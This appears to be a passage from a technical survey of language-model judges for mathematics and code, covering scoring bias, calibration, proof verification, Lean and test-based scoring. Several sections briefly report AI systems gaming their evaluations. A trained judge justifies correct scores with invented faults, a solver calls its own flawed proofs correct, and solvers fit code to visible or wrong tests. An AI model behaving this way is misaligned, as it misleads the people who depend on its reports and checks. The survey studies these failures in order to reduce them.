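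Kim and colleagues reduced the effect by telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct answer and the minimum to a completely wrong one. On MATH-500, the share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale that differed from those on the 0–5 scale by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. For code, it fell from 93.7% to 28.6%. On Arena-Hard, it was still 71.6%, presumably because a perfect answer to an open-ended request is harder to define.

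### Correcting a preference for particular numbers

If a judge prefers some numbers whatever the answer, it should also prefer them when there is no answer to judge. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, use this idea to measure and remove the preference:

1. Show the judge the instructions for the scoring task, but ask it for a random number on the scale.
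2. Record the probability of each number, and average over ten wordings of the request. Call the result *P*(*y*).
3. Compute a correction *B*(*y*) = log *U*(*y*) − log *P*(*y*), where *U*(*y*) is the probability that each number would have if all were equally likely.
4. When the judge rates a real answer, multiply the probability of each number by *e*^(λ*B*(*y*)) and rescale the results to add up to 1. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction, and the researchers choose it using examples with human scores.

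On a 1–5 scale, *U*(*y*) is 0.2. If a judge asked for a random number picks 5 with probability 0.4 and 4 with probability 0.2, the correction with λ = 1 halves the weight of 5 and leaves the weight of 4 unchanged. If the judge then rates an answer 4 with probability 0.4 and 5 with probability 0.6, the corrected probabilities are 0.57 for 4 and 0.43 for 5. The most likely score changes from 5 to 4, and the weighted score falls from 4.60 to 4.43.

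Asato and colleagues tried this on five open models. Llama and Prometheus were biased toward the highest numbers, Gemma toward both ends of the scale, and Qwen and Mistral often toward 1. The correction raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.34 to 0.38 for the coherence of summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for the similarity of two sentences. Most of the second gain came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while no other model gained more than 0.06.

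The method barely improved ratings of the helpfulness of answers on a 0–4 scale. Four of the five judges gave most answers a 3, although the most common human score was 4. Since the judges did not prefer 3 when they picked random numbers, the correction made 3 even more likely. Asking a judge for a random number therefore does not reveal every bias that affects its ratings. None of the tasks involved mathematics or code.

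### Bands, and scores the judge is unsure of

A rubric can define what each part of the scale means. *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (Wei, Wang et al., 2026) divides a 1–10 scale into three bands. A judge must give 1–3 to an answer with any factual, logical, arithmetic or commonsense error, 4–7 to one that is incomplete but partly correct, and 8–10 to one that is fully correct, concise and follows the instructions. A pass mark of 8 therefore has a definite meaning, and the answer of 20 dollars to the problem about Olivia's bagels must score 3 or less. The bands are less useful for choosing between drafts, because a draft that corrects only one of two errors stays in the lowest band.

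Wei and colleagues use the scores for training. One small model writes problems, checks that they are sound, solves them and judges the solutions, and the judge's score becomes the solver's reward. To limit the damage from bad judgments, the researchers reduce the effect of scores that the model is unsure of. For each token of the judge's output, they compute

confidence = 1 − *H* / log *V*,

where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. They average this over the whole output. The weight of a training example is the quality score of the problem times the model's confidence in that score times its confidence in the judgment of the solution. If the product is below 0.1, they use 0.1, so no example drops out completely.

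In one illustration, the solver correctly works out the speed of a train, and the weight is 0.78 × 0.91 × 0.94 = 0.67. In the other, a tank holding 240 litres fills at 12 litres a minute and leaks 4 litres a minute. The solver answers 20 minutes instead of 30, and the judge gives it a score of 0.55 out of 1. The product is 0.51 × 0.62 × 0.31 = 0.098, so the weight is 0.1, and the mistaken reward has about a seventh of the influence of the reward in the train problem.

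The formula is less sensitive than this illustration implies. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a judge that splits its probability evenly between a 3 and an 8 still has a confidence of 0.94 at that token, because log 2 is small compared with log 150,000. Averaging over the whole output further reduces the effect of this uncertainty. For a confidence of 0.31, the judge would have to spread its probability over thousands of tokens at a typical step.

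The weights nevertheless seemed to help. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 81.4% in mathematics with the full method and 68.9% without the weights. These figures are somewhat suspect because a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, graded the answers. By its grading, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters improved from 30% to 82.7% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

### Ranking and calibration

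A judge's scores rank answers well if better answers get higher scores. They are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct. A judge can do well on one and badly on the other. If it gives 0.3 to correct answers and 0.2 to wrong ones, it ranks them perfectly, but a pass mark of 0.5 would reject them all. Suppose instead that a solver is right in 90% of its attempts at an easy problem and 20% of its attempts at a hard one. A judge that gives 0.9 to every attempt at the easy problem and 0.2 to every attempt at the hard one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing among attempts at the same problem.

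A judge must rank answers to the same problem well if the program uses its scores to keep the best draft or choose among parallel attempts. Deciding when to stop revising requires calibrated scores, at least near the pass mark, because the program compares each score with that fixed number. The scores must also be calibrated for revised answers, which can score higher without being better.

Landesberg's experiment shows that the usual tests can be very misleading. GPT-5 rated four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47. Much of this came from agreement about which prompts had good answers overall. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and 67% of pairs had tied scores. Choosing the answer with the highest score achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. If a judge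 gives the same score to four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, the program must choose at random and gets an average quality of 0.74.

Landesberg recalibrated the scores of five other judges while keeping the scores in the same order. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed the quality of the chosen answers. Stronger judges chose better answers, with GPT-5.2 achieving 69.4% of the possible improvement on a sample of 500 prompts, compared with 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B.

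Pairwise judging can show differences between answers that separate scores miss. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 gave tied scores in 59.8% of cases when it rated the answers separately, but declared a tie in only 3.9% when it compared them directly. The share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2% with direct comparison, although 500 of the pairs were deliberately easy. However, with four answers and a strict accounting of the text used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. A program also cannot use pairwise wins to decide when to stop, because an answer can win a comparison and still be wrong.

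## Scoring mathematics: final answers and whole proofs

Many mathematics problems have a single correct answer, so a program can often score solutions in place of the judge. The program finds the final answer in the solver's text, compares it with a reference answer, and gives a score of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

### Matching final answers

Both steps are harder than they sound. A long solution may contain several candidate answers, some of which the solver later rejects, and the same answer can take many forms. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write the score as

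*E*(*q*, *r*, *a*) = *ψ*(*ε*(*q*, *r*), *a*),

where *q* is the question, *r* is the solver's response and *a* is the reference answer. The function *ε* picks out the candidate in *r* that best fits the question, and *ψ* returns 1 if this candidate is equivalent to *a*. For mathematical expressions, *ψ* converts both answers to a standard form by repairing small errors of notation, unifying the syntax, simplifying the algebra and making the units consistent. Then 1000 and 10³ count as the same answer.

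Most older tools check final answers with hand-written rules, which can miss an answer in an unexpected place or fail to recognize "one hundred" as 100. Chen and colleagues trained xVerify, a family of language models, for this task on about 43,000 labelled examples. On the mathematics questions in their test, the best rule-based tool agreed with the human-checked labels in 86.7% of cases, and GPT-4o agreed in 95.8%. The smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, agreed in 94.6%, and a version with 7 billion parameters agreed in 96.4%. On benchmarks that were not in the training data, the smallest model's agreement fell to 91.9%, while a version with 14 billion parameters reached 95.7%.

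These models are given the correct answer, which the judge in a revision loop doesn't have. A new problem has no reference answer, so a program can only test whether several of the solver's answers are equivalent to one another, which is how it counts a majority vote.

A matching answer also doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. Suppose a problem asks how many regions are formed inside a circle when five points on it are marked and every pair is joined with a straight line. The solver draws the cases with one, two, three and four points, counts 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions, guesses that the number always doubles and answers 16. The answer is correct, so answer matching gives the solution full marks, but the doubling rule is false, since six points give at most 31 regions. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et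 al., 2025) lists generalizing from small cases among the common faults in model-written solutions, along with circular arguments, extra assumptions and invented theorems. When a problem asks for a proof, there may also be no final answer to match.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: judging the proof and the critique

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to write proofs, judge them and judge the critiques of them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe the method. They began with 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of these on a three-level scale:

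- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof;
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details;
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

The judge learned by reinforcement learning to write a critique and then a score. If the expert's score is *s* and the judge's score is *s*′, the judge's reward is

*R*score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

If the expert scored a proof 0, a judge that scores it 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5, and a judge that scores it 1 gets no reward. The judge also has to follow the required format to get any reward.

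This reward ignores the critique. Suppose a proof should score 0 because its fourth step divides by a quantity that may be zero. A judge that misses this error, criticizes the correct second step and gives a score of 0 still receives the full reward. Training can therefore produce a judge that gives accurate scores but justifies them with nonexistent faults. In a revision loop, such a judge would lead the solver to revise the wrong step.

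To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to read the problem, the proof and the critique, and to check whether the faults in the critique exist and whether they justify the score. They trained it on critiques that mathematicians had scored, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. They then multiplied the first judge's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an invented fault could reduce the reward to zero even if the score for the proof was right. The average quality of the critiques, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores for the proofs stayed as accurate. The true gain in quality may be smaller, because the first judge had been trained to earn high scores from the meta-verifier.

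#### The solver's reward

The researchers also noticed that a solver asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate judge easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the solver for honest assessment as well as for good proofs:

*R* = 0.76 · *R*proof + 0.24 · *R*assessment.

*R*proof is the judge's score for the proof. *R*assessment is the product of two terms, 1 minus the absolute difference between the solver's own score and the judge's, and the meta-verifier's score for the solver's self-critique. The table shows the total when the meta-verifier gives the self-critique full marks.

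| Judge's score for the proof | Solver's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A solver that can't find a valid proof does better to say so than to present a flawed proof as correct, but it gains far more by fixing the flaws before it answers.

The judge's score now replaces the expert's, so a flawed proof gets full marks if the judge misses the flaw. Flaws also become harder to find as the solver improves, so Shao and colleagues retrained the judge on the solver's new proofs. The judge critiqued each proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on every critique that reported a fault. If the vote upheld enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, that score became the proof's label. If it upheld no reported fault, the label was 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or passed them to experts.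 This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

#### Revision and search

The finished model can revise its own proofs. It writes a proof and an assessment, receives both back in a new prompt and tries again until it scores its own proof 1 or has made eight attempts. This helps with hard problems because a single attempt is limited to 128,000 tokens, and the model sometimes detects a fault in its proof but has too few tokens left to fix it. On 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 IMO, the average score rose substantially as the researchers allowed more attempts. DeepSeek's own judge scored these proofs.

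For the hardest problems, the researchers used a much larger search:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and critiques each of them 64 times.
2. The program keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. It pairs each one with eight of its critiques, chosen at random but with preference for those that report faults.
4. The model writes a revised proof for each pair, which makes 512 new proofs, and these join the pool.
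5. The process repeats up to 16 times, or until one proof passes all 64 checks.

The first step alone takes 4,096 critiques. Averaging many of them gives a finer score than the three-level scale allows.

Mathematicians graded the best proofs from this search. As of November 2025, the model had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, as many as Huang and Yang's pipeline, and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and for the others the model usually identified real faults in its own work. These results are stronger evidence for the judge than the shortlist test, because people did the grading. They don't show how much of the success came from the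 critiques and how much from writing hundreds of proofs.

### Strict and lenient judges

Precision and recall separately measure a proof judge's two kinds of error, accepting wrong proofs and rejecting correct ones. Precision is the share of accepted proofs that are correct. Recall is the share of correct proofs that the judge accepts. A judge that accepts only one of many correct proofs, and no wrong ones, has perfect precision but very low recall.

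Mahdavi and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt can move a judge most of the way from one failure to the other. They tested three prompts on 204 proofs from contests held in 2025, few of which were correct. The general prompt instructs the judge to review each step. The second, from the Open Proof Corpus project, instructs it to accept a proof that would earn at least 5 of 7 points, which allows small slips. The strict prompt, from Huang and Yang's pipeline, instructs it to accept a proof only if every step is rigorously justified. Each verdict is a majority vote of five, and the table gives percentages.

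| Prompt | Qwen3-30B: precision | Qwen3-30B: recall | GPT-OSS-120B: precision | GPT-OSS-120B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18.3 | 99.9 | 41.8 | 95.5 |
| At least 5 of 7 points | 22.9 | 100.0 | 46.3 | 99.2 |
| Strict | 57.6 | 87.1 | 94.1 | 45.1 |

For every 20 correct proofs in the set, GPT-OSS-120B with the general prompt accepts 19, along with about 27 wrong ones. With the strict prompt, it accepts 9 correct proofs and hardly any wrong ones. A revision loop would often stop at a faulty proof with the general prompt, while with the strict prompt it would send back more than half of the correct proofs for repairs they don't need. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, barely reflects this difference. It was 58.2 with the general prompt and 60.9 with the strict one.

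Judging the steps separately had a similar effect to a strict prompt. On another set of 429 proofs, it raised the precision of GPT-OSS-120B from 73.6% to 89.4% but cut recall from 78.5% to 36.4%, because the judge rejected a proof if any step failed its check.

Precision also depends on how many of the proofs are correct to begin with. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 attempts by a weaker model at two very hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5 accepted seven of them, and all seven had critical errors. It correctly rejected the other 41, so its precision was zero even though its accuracy was 85%. Neither giving it a reference solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts fixed the problem. A judge's acceptances are therefore least reliable on problems the solver rarely gets right, which are also the problems where the solver most needs a judge.

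A judge may be able to score well on a benchmark without reading the mathematics. On the test set of the Open Proof Corpus, a simple rule was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1. The rule rejects any proof whose problem mentions a triangle and accepts any other proof that contains a row of three hyphens. It works because the models in the collection were bad at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separated sections with hyphens.

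A judge may learn similar shortcuts in training. When the researchers trained Qwen3-30B on the corpus, its precision on the contest proofs rose from 22.9% to 54.0% with the 5-of-7 prompt. They also tested it on problems with known final answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem so that style and topic were less useful as clues. On this test, precision rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, while recall fell from 67.4% to 17.2%. The training seems to have made the judge stricter about missing justifications without making it much better at finding incorrect mathematics.

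### Marking students' work

All of these judges read text by other models, which may be easier for them to mark than people's work. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) tested four models as judges of 224 exam answers by high-school students. The judges saw a reference solution with marks for each step, so they didn't have to work out the mathematics alone. Various models also answered the same problems in the manner of a student, and experts marked both sets of answers.

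| Judge | Exact mark, students | Exact mark, models | Off by 2 or more, students | Off by 2 or more, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second person marked 50 of the students' answers, giving the same mark as the first person for 82% of them and never differing by two points or more. People could therefore mark the students' work fairly consistently. But the researchers report no such check for the model-written answers, so some of the gap between the two sets may exist because the model-written answers are easier for anyone to mark.

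Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points. In 26, the main problem was how severely the judge treated an error. It often gave partial credit for working that followed from a miscalculation, where the marking scheme gave none. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual layout. Many of these disagreements are about how many points to deduct for an error, which matters a great deal to a student but less in a revision loop, where the judge mainly has to notice the error. Missing a gap in the logic would harm both grading and revision.

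### Solvers and referees in research

Rethlas, the research agent that Liu helped develop, gives each draft proof to a referee with an empty context. The referee receives the proof and its references but not the solver's reasoning, so a persuasive but mistaken idea in the solver's notes can't influence it. The referee then lists critical errors, gaps and hints for repair. The cycle of review and revision ends only when a report contains no errors or gaps.

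Danus, a larger system from the same group, runs several such solvers at once. Each lemma the referee accepts enters a shared graph, where any solver can build on it. One run, on a problem about combinatorial structures called matroids, produced 3,157 accepted lemmas, of which the final proof needed 499. The longest chain of dependent lemmas had 54 links. Accepting a false lemma does much more harm in this design than in a single loop. If 1% of the accepted lemmas were wrong, independently of one another, a chain of 54 would have about a 58% chance of containing no errors.

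Liu's group therefore built OSVerify, a stricter judge with two agents. The first breaks the proof into pieces and proposes as many possible errors as it can. The second decides whether each proposed error is real and, if so, whether it is minor or substantial. DeepSeekMath-V2 used its second judge in much the same way during training, whereas OSVerify checks them all while judging a proof. The group measured what share of wrong proofs a judge catches when it may reject at most 5% of the correct ones. With GPT-OSS-120B on a set of research-level lemmas, a vote over 16 verdicts caught 35.9% of the wrong proofs and OSVerify caught 58.0%. On the olympiad proofs of Hard2Verify, the figures were 69.2% and 84.7%. These estimates are rough because the sets contained only 35 and 37 correct proofs, so the 5% limit allowed only one false alarm in each.

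Liu also describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by Claude and GPT models found no errors. OSVerify then found an error affecting three places and suggested repairs. The twelve clean reports were evidently weaker evidence than they seemed, perhaps because similar models tend to miss the same errors.

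Studies of such loops often have to rely on a judge to measure their results too. In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove 398 theorems from new papers in theoretical computer science, and counted a proof as successful if at least two of three GPT-5.5 judges passed it. With up to ten rounds of critique and revision, GPT-5.6 Sol produced an accepted proof for 18.8% of the theorems in one run and for 23.6% in at least one of five runs. An agent that used GPT-5.5 to plan each proof as a network of lemmas reached 25.4% over five runs. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same proofs, the planning agent's total rose from 101 theorems to 103, but the total for a simpler agent that relied on critique and revision fell from 84 to 72. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs by hand and found them all correct. This is reassuring, but ten proofs are too few to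 settle which judge was right.

### Formal proof checkers

If a proof can be written in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, the judge's opinion is unnecessary. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so a confident tone or tidy layout has no effect. When a step fails, Lean reports where, and a solver can use the message as external feedback to try again.

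The largest demonstrations concern Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of it. Dozens of agents running its Claude model wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and never uses "sorry", a placeholder for an unproved step.

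The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Like the graph in Danus, the tree lets many agents work in parallel and build on each other's results. But in Prove2Me, Lean checks every link, so even a chain of thousands of lemmas doesn't accumulate errors.

The work soon became faster. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a formalization of the theorem that took 30 hours. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the formal proof using an early version of Fable 5.2, general tools and a shared database.

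Mathematicians had known a proof of the theorem since the 1990s, so the agents had a proof to follow. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalization can now do. Formal checking has since extended to new mathematics. Liu recounts that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude appeared in November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note, rather than as a conventional paper.

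Lean's precision is essentially perfect for the statement in the file, but its recall on ordinary written proofs is much lower. A correct proof may fail if it is translated clumsily or needs a definition that Lean's library lacks. A failed formalization therefore doesn't show that the original proof was wrong, and the solver may still need a judge to check it.

Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If someone stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for exponents divisible by 4, Lean would accept a far easier proof, since Fermat himself could prove the case *n* = 4. If a theorem's assumptions contradict one another, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. In September 2026, OpenAI released a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines, and critics publicly questioned whether the formal statement matched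 the informal one.

When there are hundreds of theorems, language models often have to compare the two statements. For TCSAlgBench, the researchers used a model to translate the theorems into Lean, without their proofs. Two other models then checked for trivial or empty statements and compared each formal version with a translation back into English, which was produced without access to the original. Only 221 of the 398 theorems had a version that compiled and passed both models' checks, and the researchers still describe those versions as provisional.

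## Scoring code: test cases and judges that only read the program

Few programs come with a proof that they are correct, so programmers usually run a program on selected inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. An input and its expected output form a test case. Test results are external feedback, like Lean's error messages, but they cover only the inputs that someone thought to include.

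### All-or-nothing scores and pass rates

Suppose a program faces *K* tests, and *s*ₖ is 1 if it passes test *k* and 0 if it fails. Its pass rate is

*r* = (1/*K*) Σ *s*ₖ,

or the number of tests passed divided by the number run. The all-or-nothing score is 1 if *r* = 1 and 0 otherwise.

The two scores can differ greatly for the same wrong program. Suppose the task is to return the *n*th prime number, and the ten tests use *n* = 1 to 8, 50 and 1,000. Program A contains a list of the first eight primes and returns 0 for any other *n*. Program B finds the primes correctly and stores them in order, but it looks up position *n*. Python counts positions from 0, so B always returns the prime after the one requested, such as 3 instead of 2.

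| Program | Tests passed | All-or-nothing score | Pass rate | Repair needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0.8 | Write a method for finding primes |
| B | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | Subtract 1 from the position |

The all-or-nothing scores show the solver only that both programs are wrong. The pass rates would suggest that A is nearly finished and B is hopeless, when the reverse is true, so a loop that kept the draft with the highest pass rate would discard B.

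The individual test results are much more useful. A solver that sees 3, 5 and 7 where the tests expected 2, 3 and 5 can easily spot B's mistake. The solver may receive this raw output or a judge's critique based on it. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) describes the usual cycle of a coding agent as inspecting the code, proposing a change, running the tests and revising. It is less clear how much the tests contribute. Agentless, a system that locates the fault and repairs it without repeatedly running the code, gets competitive results on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs.

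### Pass rate as a training reward

Researchers have also used the pass rate as a reward in reinforcement learning, for a sensible reason. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of programs for each problem, and training favours those with above-average rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If every program in the group fails at least one test, every all-or-nothing reward is 0. No program is above average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The programs' pass rates will often differ, so rewarding the pass rate still gives the model a signal.

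Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* that this signal did not make models better at programming. They trained three open models on 3,521 problems from LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench, two collections of Python contest problems, and tested them on another 403. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and only the reward differed between runs. They also tried RLOO, a method that compares each reward with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.

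The table shows the results as percentages. Pass@1 is the probability that a single program passes all the tests, and pass@16 is the probability that at least one of 16 does.

| Model and method | Pass@1, all-or-nothing reward | Pass@1, pass-rate reward | Pass@16, all-or-nothing reward | Pass@16, pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
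| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Two percentage points are only about eight problems here, so no single row shows that pass-rate rewards do harm. But pass-rate rewards led to a lower pass@16 in all four comparisons, and to at most a slightly higher pass@1. Under GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster at first with the pass rate, but the difference was almost gone by the end. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, and neither did switching to the all-or-nothing reward after the first third of training.

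Li and colleagues argue that the problem arose because the pass rate is a bad measure of how close a program is to being correct. There was no shortage of partial scores, since 47.2% of programs in groups where the rewards differed had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. If programs A and B formed a group of their own, the mean reward would be 0.4, and training would make A's approach more likely and B's less likely.

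To look for this effect, the researchers took 392 problems on which an early version of the model had written no fully correct program, and got a correct solution to each from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. They then measured whether one training step on the pass rates made the small model more likely to write that solution. On the whole, the step made almost no difference, because some programs in a group made the solution more likely and others made it less likely.

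DeepSeek-R1 also compared the failed programs with the correct solutions. The researchers classed a program as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a shortcut or was too slow, and as helpful if it was close to the solution and a small patch could plausibly fix it. Of the 318 problems with both kinds of program, 116 (36.5%) had a harmful program with a higher pass rate than any helpful one. With other prompts, or with GPT-5.4 as the judge, this share ranged from 28.8% to 37.4%. The pass rate is therefore a poor guide, though it still has some value because the best helpful program did at least as well in most cases.

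One of the harmful programs passed 84% of its tests. The task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. The program multiplied all the numbers together and divided by each in turn. This is mathematically correct if no entry is zero, but on large grids the product became so long that the program ran out of time. A fast solution needs a different method, such as combining the products of the numbers before and after each position. Another program for the same task passed fewer tests because of a logical error, but the researchers judged it a more useful starting point.

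Li and colleagues studied training, not revision, so partial test results may still help when a solver can read the failed tests and revise its code. But their findings are a reason for caution when choosing which failed draft to revise next, since the draft with the highest pass rate may need a complete rewrite.

### Too few tests, and wrong ones

A perfect pass rate is weak evidence that a program is correct if the tests are bad. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, checked the tests in CoderEval, a benchmark with 230 Java and 230 Python problems. For 59 problems, the benchmark's own reference solution failed the tests. For another nine, an empty function passed them, and for 18 more, a function that only returned a fixed value such as 0 or null passed. The researchers discarded all 86 problems, almost a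 fifth of the benchmark.

An inadequate test lets a revision loop accept an incorrect program. A wrong test does more damage because it rejects every correct program in every round, so the solver either uses up its rounds or changes a correct program to satisfy the test.

When nobody has written tests, a model can write them, but its tests may repeat the mistakes in its solution. If the model misreads "at least 18" as "over 18", its program will turn away people who are exactly 18, and its tests will probably expect that. In *OpenCodeInstruct*, Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B write solutions to about five million programming questions, along with ten tests for each solution. The pass rates clustered at 0 and 1. They attribute the many perfect scores to the model's tendency to treat its own solutions as correct, and the many zeros to incorrect tests or to programs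 that could not run properly, for instance because they took too long.

The same model also rated each solution for meeting the requirements, logical correctness and handling of unusual inputs. Ahmad and colleagues compared these ratings with the tests as ways to choose training data for a smaller model. The smaller model solved 83.1% of HumanEval, a set of 164 introductory Python problems, after training on 500,000 solutions that had passed all their tests. It solved 84.8% after training on solutions with the top rating, and 82.9% after training on a random selection. Solutions that had failed every test still gave 80.0%, which suggests that many of them were sound. The advantage of the ratings over the tests is only about three problems. It also does not show that a judge is better than tests at checking a single program, because variety matters as well as correctness when choosing training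 data.

A solver that can see every test may write a program just to fit them, as in program A, so benchmarks measure success with hidden tests. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) explains that, for bugs in real software, a correct repair must pass the new tests that developers added with the original fix and must not break any test that already passed. Someone facing a new bug normally has only the existing tests, which can show that a repair has broken something else, but often not whether it has fixed the bug.

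### Judges that read the code

Some programs are hard to test. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies, gives the examples of programs that collect data from websites or train AI models. Running model-written code is also a security risk unless it runs in isolation. A judge that only reads the program avoids both problems.

*ICE-Score* (Zhuo, 2023) had GPT-3.5 identify a problem's requirements, compare the code with them and give a score from 0 to 4. Among programs for the same problem, the scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.34 with the test results. BLEU, an older method that counts the words and phrases a program shares with a reference solution, did worse, at 0.27. The judge's correlation stayed at 0.34 when it was also shown a reference solution.

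*CodeJudge* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) separates the analysis from the verdict. The judge lists the required functions, examines the program's logic and reports anything missing. A second prompt turns this report into a yes or no. For partial credit, the judge looks for eight common faults, each with a fixed severity. A missing import is negligible, a failure to handle unusual inputs is small, a logical error is major, and a call to an undefined function is fatal. A weighted sum of the faults gives a score from 0 to 1.

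One example shows how reading a program can complement testing it. The task is to alphabetize the letters of each word in a sentence. One program sorts the letters but doesn't join them back into words, so it crashes on every input. Another is empty, and both fail all the tests. Without a reference solution, ICE-Score gave both programs 2 out of 4. CodeJudge gave 0.5 to the program with the missing step and 0 to the empty one.

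CodeJudge was much less reliable on hard problems. With GPT-3.5 as the judge and no reference solution, its yes-or-no verdicts were right for 73.1% of programs on introductory problems but only 57.0% on competition problems. A reference solution raised these figures to 80.6% and 68.3%, but a judge in a revision loop rarely has one. Tong and Zhang examined 600 wrong verdicts. The judge had misunderstood the code's logic in 53%, misidentified the requirements in 26%, and, in the other 21%, required error handling that the task often did not need. When the researchers also told the judge to think step by step, it sometimes corrected the program and then assessed the corrected version. In a revision loop, the judge could therefore accept a program with a bug it had already found.

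Crupi and colleagues tested eight models as judges of 2,686 functions, without reference solutions. The best, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 72% of the correct Java functions but also 50% of the wrong ones. In Python, it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones. Its agreement with the test results, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. CodeJudge's prompt did no better overall, at 0.15 and 0.11.

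GPT-4-turbo was also harsher on correct code written by people than on correct code written by models. It rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which passed their tests, but only 28% of correct Java functions overall. In another experiment, the researchers took functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted and rewrote them without changing what they did, for example by renaming a variable. It then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. When the researchers inserted a bug, it rejected at least 88% of the functions, but some of those rejections may have been reactions to the change in wording rather than to the bug.

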